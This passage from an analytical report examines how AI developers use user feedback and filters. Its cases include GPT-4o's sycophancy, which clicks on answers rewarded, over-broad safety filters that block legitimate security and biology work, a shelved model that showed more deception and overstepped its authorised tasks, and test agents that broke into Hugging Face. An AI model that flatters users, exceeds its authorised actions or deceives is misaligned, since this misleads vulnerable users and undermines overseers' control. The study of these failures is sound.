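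OpenAI still uses some account-level checks, and may check everything that some users ask GPT-5.6 after a run of risky requests. GPT-5.3-Codex is no longer available to people who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, as KenkoGeek (2026) lamented on OpenAI's developer forum in June. OpenAI added clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts to Codex on 29 October, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. Clearer explanations should make user reports more precise, but they do not reduce the number of wrongful blocks.

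### A reported rollback in July

Guardian, another safeguard in Codex, reviews the actions that Codex is about to take on a user's computer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), an article on an independent blog, reports that Guardian began to flag an everyday command as attempted data theft after an update on 9 July 2026 gave it new written instructions. The command uploads code to a developer's own private storage. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July.

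The article quotes OpenAI's release note, which refers to "rolling back a prompting regression". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI withdrew the new instructions because they had made something worse. The quoted note does not mention blocked uploads or whether users or OpenAI's staff discovered the fault. OpenAI could plausibly have fixed the fault in four days, because changing written instructions does not require retraining the model.

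The article also claims, without citing a source, that OpenAI gives higher priority to retuning filters that receive more feedback. It says that every member of a team must verify separately for trusted access, but OpenAI lets companies request access for a whole team.

The article's list of public complaints is easier to check. It includes at least ten substantive complaints filed on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July by people doing system administration, government software work, defensive security and other tasks. These complaints show that the filters interrupt legitimate work, but not how often. Most ChatGPT users, unlike the people who filed these complaints, don't know how to use an issue tracker.

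### Trusted access

Trusted access loosens the safeguards for some people without changing the general filter. In OpenAI's pilot, individuals verify their identity on a web page, and security researchers who need even more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. Verified users still may not steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers security work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and the newer Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted organisations. Neither programme includes Fable, so its filter stays the same for a verified virologist, who must use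 a different model to get more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results obtained with Mythos and Opus models, but acknowledged that life science research tasks were still blocked in the company's most capable model. Scientists had to wait for an access programme, which the company called one of its highest priorities.

Even an open verification programme can put people off. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* complained of having to supply government identification and a selfie video when already "paying $2400 a year". On *Ask HN*, a user who had verified wrote that the rerouting to GPT-5.2 had come back. OpenAI said it was planning request-level checks because the programme would not suit everyone.

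Trusted access also makes complaints harder to interpret. If 100 security engineers reported wrongful blocks every month and 70 of them joined the programme, complaints would fall to 30 even though the general filter had not improved. The developer would also lose reports on that filter from many of the people best able to judge whether a blocked request was harmless. OpenAI expects to learn from early participants, but they will be reporting on looser safeguards than the public has.

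### The case for a wide margin and the people it shuts out

Anthropic's main argument for a broad filter is that waiting for much more refined safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. If the filter wrongly blocks a student's question, the student still gets an answer from a weaker model, but if it misses a request for help with a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

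A margin also helps against jailbreaks. If a filter blocks only dangerous requests, any trick that gets slightly past it reaches something dangerous. With a margin, the same trick may reach only routine work, which is what Anthropic believes happened in the Amazon case. But critics can cite the same case. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same exploit demonstration, blocking it in Fable 5 doesn't stop attackers from getting it, and it deprives defenders of some useful help. The margin is then worthwhile only if it helps keep attackers from the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is encouraging, but the model had several other safeguards and had been publicly available for only three days.

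The danger in biology is more than hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports the company's September statement that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. That wording does not establish that the scientists wanted a weapon. If Anthropic is right, though, the case supports a wide margin in filtering and weakens the case for trusted access, because a professional identity does not guarantee good intentions.

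The harm to people whom the filters shut out is hard to measure. A vaccine researcher or a security engineer may lose the best available tool because their work resembles the misuse that developers fear. If a filter delays a treatment by a year, user feedback will not record the delay. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, told his followers that concentrating AI capabilities slows scientific progress and is a net negative for humanity, as Goldman reported. He was protesting against limits on AI research, but biologists could say much the same.

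The argument for a wide margin is much stronger if the margin is temporary. Anthropic took about two months to narrow the biology filter, which seems reasonable given the stakes. It made the cybersecurity filter stricter in July, and in help page text from September it still tells users to expect high fallback rates, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. The margin has shrunk for people with everyday health questions, but professional biologists and security engineers mostly still have to apply for trusted access.

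## Case reports: harmful behaviour that testing missed

Anthropic knew before launch that Fable 5's filters would annoy people, but OpenAI was surprised by how flattering its April 2025 GPT-4o update was, partly because the users who tried it before release had liked it. OpenAI's own account, published within days, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) explain most of what happened. The latter draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

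### How the update passed its tests

Engineers had produced many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

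HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably made this worse by rewarding agreeable answers.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. Engineers would have to train the same update with and without them and compare the results. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

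The OpenAI safety tests that could stop a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They could therefore miss a model applauding an ordinary user's reckless plan. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, as this kind of flattery and excessive agreement is called, although its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

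OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. But OpenAI has an interest in remembering the warning as vague, and the employees may have an interest in remembering it as clear.

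OpenAI's test results were good, but its own experts had doubts. The company went ahead with the launch because users had responded well, and it has since called this the wrong decision.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release note, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. Users who noticed the flattery therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had intended it.

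Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The user was presumably testing the model, which made the fault much easier to see. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. The Decoder (2025) reported that by Saturday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (flatters) and had promised a fix.

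OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

### The three parts that feedback played

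User feedback probably helped cause the fault, because OpenAI trained the model on clicks. The company then released the model partly because of user feedback from A/B tests. After the release, user feedback helped expose the fault within days. OpenAI was listening to users throughout, so the different results need explaining.

OpenAI's A/B tests missed the flattery partly because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. A user who enjoys being called a genius can improve the results on all of these, and may not recognise the flattery until the model praises something absurd. After release, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling other users geniuses too.

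An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If 10,000 users (an invented number) had tried HH before launch, about seven of them would have been in this group. Even if the model had made all seven worse, the average rating would hardly have moved, and some of the seven might have clicked thumbs-up. OpenAI made the estimate after releasing a later model, GPT-5, so the share among HH's users may have been different.

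After the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery. But HH's users had also been more likely to return each day, so a measure based on return visits could have favoured the same model. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that users are doing well.

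### The fault that the rollback left behind

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as more balanced, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but later acknowledged that such changes have a more limited effect than retraining.

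Altman and other leaders had warning of this milder fault in March, when they received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders meant their emails as praise, and a system that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have filed them that way, even though anyone who read them could see that something was wrong.

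OpenAI's investigators searched its records for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of what happened over that spring and summer. The cases also don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis and how often it failed to help someone who was already in one.

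When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend, and they wanted the old behaviour back. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers and did not withdraw it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's most sycophantic model by OpenAI's own scores. The users' grief was real, and a company that listens to its customers would find it hard to ignore, but it was a poor guide to whether the model was safe for them.

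OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen to users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
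- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase, in some cases, for users who want to give direct feedback before launch
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

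The A/B figures are the better evidence because they come from a random sample of real answers. A model trained to lower its score on a test may learn to avoid the flattery that the test detects while keeping other kinds. OpenAI also used the A/B test sensibly, to count how often the fault occurred, whereas in April it had relied on whether people liked the answers.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of OpenAI's default model with an October update that more than 170 mental health experts helped prepare. The rate of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health. OpenAI had built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost certain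 to score poorly. The improvement in ordinary use was probably much smaller.

This testing had a gap, because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that assessed GPT-5, praised its advice but found that the model could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. By August 2026, OpenAI was testing models in simulated conversations that change depending on the model's answers, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). This document has no separate section on sycophancy, though it still covers emotional reliance. It also describes test questions taken from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, so those users' reports may have helped OpenAI check later models.

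It is harder to say whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. The best evidence that it can is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended and could block its use even inside the company. But a model that acts without permission is an obvious danger in a product that carries out tasks on its own, so OpenAI might have stopped it without any lesson from 2025. The decision also doesn't establish that the company would stop a model for flattering people.

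The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer parallel, because OpenAI again, as in April 2025, gave more weight to encouraging results from live use than to worrying results from its own tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

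OpenAI had a better case this time. It had deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult, and it says it looked for undesirable answers given to real users, which is much more relevant than counting thumbs-up clicks. But answers about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so a small live trial could easily miss an increase. OpenAI's document does not give the trial's size, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring the result should be.

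There is little evidence from the alpha phase. OpenAI ran a preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 and asked participants for feedback on its safeguards, but it admitted only selected organisations, not individual users. Corporate customers can report wrongly blocked work, but they are poorly placed to notice what a chatbot says to a lonely person.

OpenAI now announces small changes. In its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026, it said that a GPT-5.5 update would sound more natural and give fewer overly long answers. The entry also mentions a discontinued feature, but no known weaknesses in the model's behaviour. Outsiders cannot check how much weight OpenAI now gives to hands-on testers.

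### Other failures that became public

Several other companies have had to change or withdraw a feature after a public failure. Some of these features were in previews or betas, and others were in ordinary releases.

| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed, and how | Time until action | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat preview, February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love in long conversations | Preview users and journalists, in posts and articles | 10 days after launch | Limited chats to 5 turns each and 50 a day |
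| Google's Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Historically false pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | Users, on social media | About 3 weeks after launch, but only days after the pictures spread widely | Paused images of people, then brought them back with a new model from August |
| Apple's beta news summaries, January 2025 | False headlines attributed to news organisations | The BBC, in a complaint to Apple | About 5 weeks after the BBC made its complaint public | Switched off summaries for news apps |
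| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | Users and campaigners, who saw the posts on X | About a day | Deleted posts, paused written replies and removed instructions |
| xAI's Grok, early 2026 | Sexualised edits of photos of real people | People in the photos, journalists and regulators | Roughly 2 weeks after the edits began to spread | Limited image tools on X to subscribers, then blocked such edits of real people |

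Developers usually responded first by switching something off or restricting it. Microsoft limited the length of chats, which kept most people out of the long conversations where the trouble occurred but did not improve the model's behaviour. Google's failure came from an attempt to fix an earlier problem. The company had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where that made no sense. Google also said that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

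Grok's posts in July 2025 drew the quickest response. Anyone could see them on X, whereas a private conversation with ChatGPT may be seen only by the user. But xAI could also remove a few lines of instructions quickly, so the speed can't be attributed to publicity alone.

These cases do not show how well ordinary feedback buttons work. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that several journalists had already contacted him about GPT-4o's flattery by 30 April. OpenAI's account mentions user feedback but does not separate clicks inside ChatGPT from posts on social media or calls from reporters. It is therefore unclear whether enough people clicked thumbs-down on Friday to prompt a response, or whether the company acted because it was embarrassed. The same uncertainty applies to the other cases, except Apple's, where the BBC complained directly.

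Case reports also leave out every fault that nobody noticed. The table could include only failures that became public, so its five cases don't show that users usually catch what testing misses. The flattery of March 2025 was nearly left out too. It caused no great outcry at the time and became widely known largely because a worse version followed a month later.

Most of the details also come from the developer, which chooses what to disclose. OpenAI was unusually frank about GPT-4o and admitted mistakes that outsiders could not have proved. But the chat channel about sycophancy and the return to a version with the same fault came out only through press interviews with 40 employees. Most failures have not had reporting on that scale.

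### Harm to people who are not users

Some AI failures hurt people who were not using the product. Apple's false summaries misrepresented the BBC's reporting, but iPhone owners who believed them had no reason to complain. Grok altered photos of women at the request of other people, who were often satisfied with the result. People who never see an answer can't use the thumbs-down button under it. To hear from them, a company needs a channel that works without an account, and staff who treat their complaints as reports about the model as well as requests to delete a picture.

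In 2026, developers' models entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. MacRumors (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Hugging Face could not report the attack through the rating and feedback buttons available to users. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. According to Rai, by late September OpenAI was reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and warned that it might find more incidents.

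## How often users report, how accurate they are and how staff use the reports

Someone has to read a sample of the answers that nobody complained about to find out how many bad answers users don't report. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, the chatbot it put on a public website in August 2022. The model was crude by today's standards, but Meta's data are probably still the best public evidence on the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't state on their transparency pages how many users rate answers or how many bad answers go unreported.

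### Meta's check on its users' flags

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022. The users were adults in the United States who had agreed to share their conversations. A permanent banner told them that the model had problems and that their feedback could help improve it. They could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message, and a thumbs-down opened a short list of reasons.

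About 31% of users gave some feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one reaction. These shares are high, perhaps because of the banner. But users gave a thumbs-down to only 2.2% of the bot's roughly 2.76 million messages and flagged about 0.10% as inappropriate.

Meta then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the messages. Three people read each one, and the majority decided whether it was good or bad and, if bad, why. They found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate. They also judged messages that users had already reacted to:

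| User's reaction | Bot messages | Share the raters called good |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Raters judged that 54.2% of the messages users flagged as inappropriate were bad, compared with 17.5% of the messages that drew no reaction, so the flags were informative. But if staff had acted on every flag without checking, they would have corrected many messages that the raters thought were fine.

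### One inappropriate message in twenty

Users flagged 0.10% of messages, and 54.2% of the flagged messages were bad, so correct flags covered about 0.054% of all messages. Raters found 1.1% of messages inappropriate, which suggests that users caught roughly 5% of the inappropriate messages.

0.10% × 54.2% ÷ 1.1% ≈ 5%

Users therefore flagged at most about 5% of inappropriate messages. The bot sent roughly 30,000 of these messages, and users correctly flagged about 1,200 to 1,500. The lower figure uses the paper's count of 2,272 flags, which is 0.08% of messages, not 0.10%, and would reduce the estimate to 4%.

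The calculation assumes that the raters' samples were representative. The 1.1% probably comes from about 6,000 bot messages, of which fewer than 70 were inappropriate, so the percentage could be noticeably too high or too low by chance alone.

The limit of one in twenty applies only to flags with the "inappropriate" label. It is a limit because the raters may have called some flagged messages bad for another reason, such as making no sense. The estimate leaves out any inappropriate messages that users gave a thumbs-down but labelled "off topic".

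BlenderBot 3 also had a safety filter, which replaced messages it judged unsafe with a stock reply. The 1.1% are messages that got past this filter, so users were asked to catch the unsafe messages it had missed, which may have been harder to recognise than the ones it stopped.

The average combines groups of users with very different reporting rates. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 26% of conversations met it. The same calculation gives about 9% for ordinary conversations and 2% for adversarial ones, although the bot's messages were inappropriate four times as often in the adversarial group (2.4% against 0.59%). Adversarial users may report less because they are often pleased when they provoke the bot into saying something vile.

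A low reporting rate matters less when a fault recurs often. If each occurrence has an independent 5% chance of being correctly flagged, staff have about a 40% chance of receiving at least one correct flag for a fault that occurs ten times, and a better than 99% chance if it occurs 100 times. But if everyone who encounters the fault enjoys it or fails to recognise it, 100 occurrences may produce no flags.

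### Whose judgement counts

The estimate treats the majority view of three paid raters as correct, but users' measured accuracy depends on the voting rule. In an earlier, smaller check of BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if at least one of three raters disliked it. Under that rule, raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Under the majority rule in the later data, they agreed with about 51% of dislikes and 90% of likes. The two checks used different samples, and the earlier one covered a smaller version of the model, but requiring a majority to count a dislike would lower agreement with users' dislikes and raise agreement with their likes.

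The choice of rule matters for safety. If only one rater in three recognises a slur in a message, the majority will call the message good, and the user who flagged it will look unreliable. Some of the 45.8% of flags that raters rejected may be of this kind, while others may be jokes, slips or malice. Malice was probably not the main reason, since raters rejected only somewhat more of the "inappropriate" flags in adversarial conversations (50%) than in ordinary ones (44%).

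The mix of users can also change while the model stays the same. Before launch, Meta ran a small advertising campaign to attract testers, and their conversations were much less adversarial than those that followed the press coverage. After launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A developer that compared flags from the two periods could easily mistake a change in users for a change in the model's safety.

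Small numbers of reports also make rates hard to compare. In the early data, users flagged 0.16% of the largest model's messages as rude or inappropriate and 0.04% of the smallest model's. This fourfold difference is based on about 15 flags for the largest model and 6 for the smallest. Shuster and colleagues cautioned that they had collected the two sets of data at different times and that the sets might not be comparable.

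### Complaints inside the conversation

Many dissatisfied users never use a rating button and just tell the chatbot that it got something wrong. These messages are not user reports in the sense used here, because they are addressed to the chatbot and the company's staff may never read them. However, researchers can find them in conversation logs, and recent studies have tried to count how often users send them.

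Much of this work uses WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. People agreed to share their logs in return for free access, and according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the collection ran from April 2023 to May 2024. Even studies published this year may therefore describe reactions to models now more than two years old. People with confidential work or an embarrassing problem also had good reason to use a different service.

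Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same project for a figure of 3.89% of 1.02 million conversations. Part of the gap arises because the first figure excludes conversations with only one exchange, where users cannot give feedback in a second message. The underlying counts also do not match exactly, perhaps because they come from different versions of the project.

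Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found far more feedback. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in conversations sampled from WildChat, and in 165 of 179 follow-up messages overall. Their definition is much broader and includes rewording a request or asking for something the answer left out, such as an axis label on a chart. The results are therefore useful for studying how people work with chatbots, but they do not amount to a 90% complaint rate.

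Software that looks for feedback also makes many mistakes. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of its picks were wrong. *WildFeedback* reports better agreement between GPT-4 and human labellers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which matters more for finding faults.

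### Refusals are rare, and praise can be a warning

Most complaints in the logs were about poor answers rather than caution. Liu and colleagues sampled answers that came before complaints, answers that came before praise and random answers. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and under 1% in WildChat. They were no more common before complaints than in the other samples.

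Safety complaints of either kind were a small part of the total, which is consistent with the expectation that wrongful blocks outnumber missed harms among them. The small share does not show that users tolerate refusals, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no follow-up message to study. These logs also come from models without the deliberately broad filters of Fable 5, whose users might well complain mostly about wrongful blocks.

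More worryingly, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, according to Perspective API, an automated tool that rates how offensive a text is. The tool makes errors, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Some users in LMSYS praised it as part of an attempt to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer that treated all praise as a sign of quality would count some of its false negatives as successes.

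### Why people stay silent

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users about writing, coding, image editing, research and search. They grouped the obstacles to good feedback into common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is probably the most important for safety, because users may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a sound one.

The paper also draws on research in organisations which found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the time, thought and social drawbacks. Someone who wants a working spreadsheet benefits from telling the chatbot that a formula is wrong, but gains little from explaining the fault to a company that has not promised to reply. This may be one reason so much feedback consists of comments such as "wrong".

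The researchers then built an interface with six aids for giving feedback and compared it with ChatGPT. Each of 20 participants completed two tasks, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. This suggests that users give little feedback partly because of how the interface is designed, which developers could change. But the participants had a clear goal and knew when an answer fell short of it. Such aids would draw fewer reports from users who believe a false answer, and none from users who wanted a harmful one.

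### What people want from a refusal

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people online and had each judge eight exchanges, giving 3,840 ratings in total. Participants read a request and a motive for making it, such as wanting classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book or wanting jokes to use against a group of people. They then saw an answer, ranging from a flat refusal to full compliance, and rated their reactions.

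Participants preferred full compliance whether the motive was innocent or malicious. The motive had a negligible effect on their ratings, which depended far more on whether the answer matched their expectations. This is weak evidence about real wrongdoers, because the participants were role-playing and a person who pretends to want offensive jokes has nothing at stake. But it is consistent with the real logs, in which some users praised a model for complying with improper requests.

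Participants liked "partial compliance" best of the refusals. The model gives general information, leaves out details that someone could act on and never says that it is refusing. This cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. It may be a sensible way to treat people whose intentions are unclear, but, like a hidden filter, it can lead them to report that the model is poor rather than overcautious. Complaints about refusals could therefore fall sharply even if the model withheld the same information.

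### What happens to reports inside a company

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI products. Eleven also took part in exercises to design better reports and procedures. Their products included search engines, recommendation systems and translation tools. One participant had built a website where people could try an unreleased chatbot and report its faults.

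The participants valued users mainly because their own teams had blind spots. One pointed out that nobody on the development team spoke the language of a product they were meant to check. A participant also found that users' bad experiences persuaded business owners far more than graphs of a model's bias did. Three participants had chosen to pursue fairness problems outside their official duties.

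Yet all 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. When developers asked one of them what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, and that person could offer only a complicated story, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". The BlenderBot data show why that percentage is hard to work out from reports. Staff can count the users who complained, but unless they check a sample of the other users, they don't know how many had the same experience and said nothing.

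Combining the reports is also difficult. In ordinary data labelling, a company might discard the work of someone who always disagrees with the majority. Participants said that this person may be the one they most need to hear from, because he or she notices a harm that others miss. One wanted to know why "auditor number 39" objected to something everybody else had accepted. Another asked how to find the most valuable information in thousands of written reports. Counting votes is fast but can hide the best report, and a company may not want to pay for the staff needed to read them all.

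Privacy rules make user reports harder to judge. All 12 participants had trouble getting information about users' backgrounds, so they often could not tell whether an unusual complaint came from someone with relevant experience. Collecting more personal data would help, but it might discourage people from complaining.

Eight of the 12 participants said that companies prioritise some users' problems over others'. One explained that if researchers at a major institution and one person at a community college raised concerns about the same product, the business team would have to put the researchers first. The participant called this "yelling power". Another said that data scientists wanted large-scale, quantitative evidence before they would approve studies with a new group of people, but that there was too little of it because nobody had previously treated the group as users.

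Six participants worried about publicity. One said that users had looked for the worst output they could find and publicised it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. This hinders a team trying to fix the fault, but private reporting also spares the company an outcry like the one over GPT-4o's flattery.

These interviews are good evidence that such obstacles exist, but 12 people are too few to show how common they are. All of them worked in the United States, most at large companies. All also cared about the problem enough to volunteer, so teams that care less may do worse. The interviews took place before most companies had a mass-market chatbot, so today's safety teams may have better tools for sorting reports and far more reports to sort.

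### Users who go looking for faults

A company or researcher can ask users to search for faults instead of waiting for complaints. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues tested this with 17 people who had no technical training. The participants examined Perspective API, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Checking such a system normally means labelling thousands of comments. Here, each participant labelled a small number, and the researchers' tool predicted how that person would judge the rest and showed where the predictions differed from the system's scores.

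The participants found problems that experts had already documented, as well as others that had received little attention. They found that the system gave too little weight to veiled hate (false negatives) and penalised slurs that the groups once targeted by them have since reclaimed (false positives). Ordinary users seem able to recognise both kinds of error when shown a broad set of cases, which suggests that normal reports are lopsided largely because of what people happen to see and what they want from the system.

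The predictions are a weak point because they may show a participant disagreements that he or she would not endorse after reading the comments. The study also measured which problems people could find, so it cannot show how often those problems affect the public. For example, seventeen people can establish that a filter mishandles reclaimed slurs, but not what share of its decisions are wrong.

Later projects have tried to make such findings easier to use. *WeAudit* (2025) developed a system for auditing generative AI, alone or in groups, after consulting users and the staff who would receive the results, and tested it in a three-week study. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects ordinary conversations from a community and records what each user was trying to do and whether the user thought it had worked. Safety reports often omit the user's purpose, and when they include it, staff usually have no evidence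 of it beyond the user's own account.

### Failures that neither logs nor interviews can count

Logs and interviews both indicate that detailed reports are scarce and that the people who send them are not representative of everyone affected. Both also miss some harms. When a user believes a dangerous answer, the log contains the answer, but nothing in the user's behaviour shows that it was a failure. Interviewees cannot describe harms they never recognised. People who left after a bad experience are missing from later logs, and people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot may never appear in either source.

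BlenderBot 3's list of reasons had no entry for harmless messages that the filter blocked, so there is no equivalent of the one-in-twenty estimate for wrongful blocks. To produce one, a developer would have to draw a random sample of blocked requests, ask qualified people which were harmless and check how many of those had led to a complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records to do this for their own filters. Until one of them publishes the result, outsiders can't tell whether 200 complaints about a filter reflect 400 wrongful blocks or 40,000.

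## Experiments that turn user reports into a safer model or filter

BlenderBot 3's users correctly flagged only about one in twenty inappropriate messages, but a developer may be able to use such flags to train software that recognises the rest. Meta tried this, and in 2023 Xu and colleagues described how the company had turned users' reactions into training data for a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Their paper is probably still the fullest public account of the process, and it includes failed attempts.

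### From a click to a new model

Reports become training data in roughly five steps.

1. The developer removes unreliable reporters. Some people click carelessly or try to teach a chatbot to be offensive, so the developer looks for users whose labels are often suspicious and discards some or all of them.
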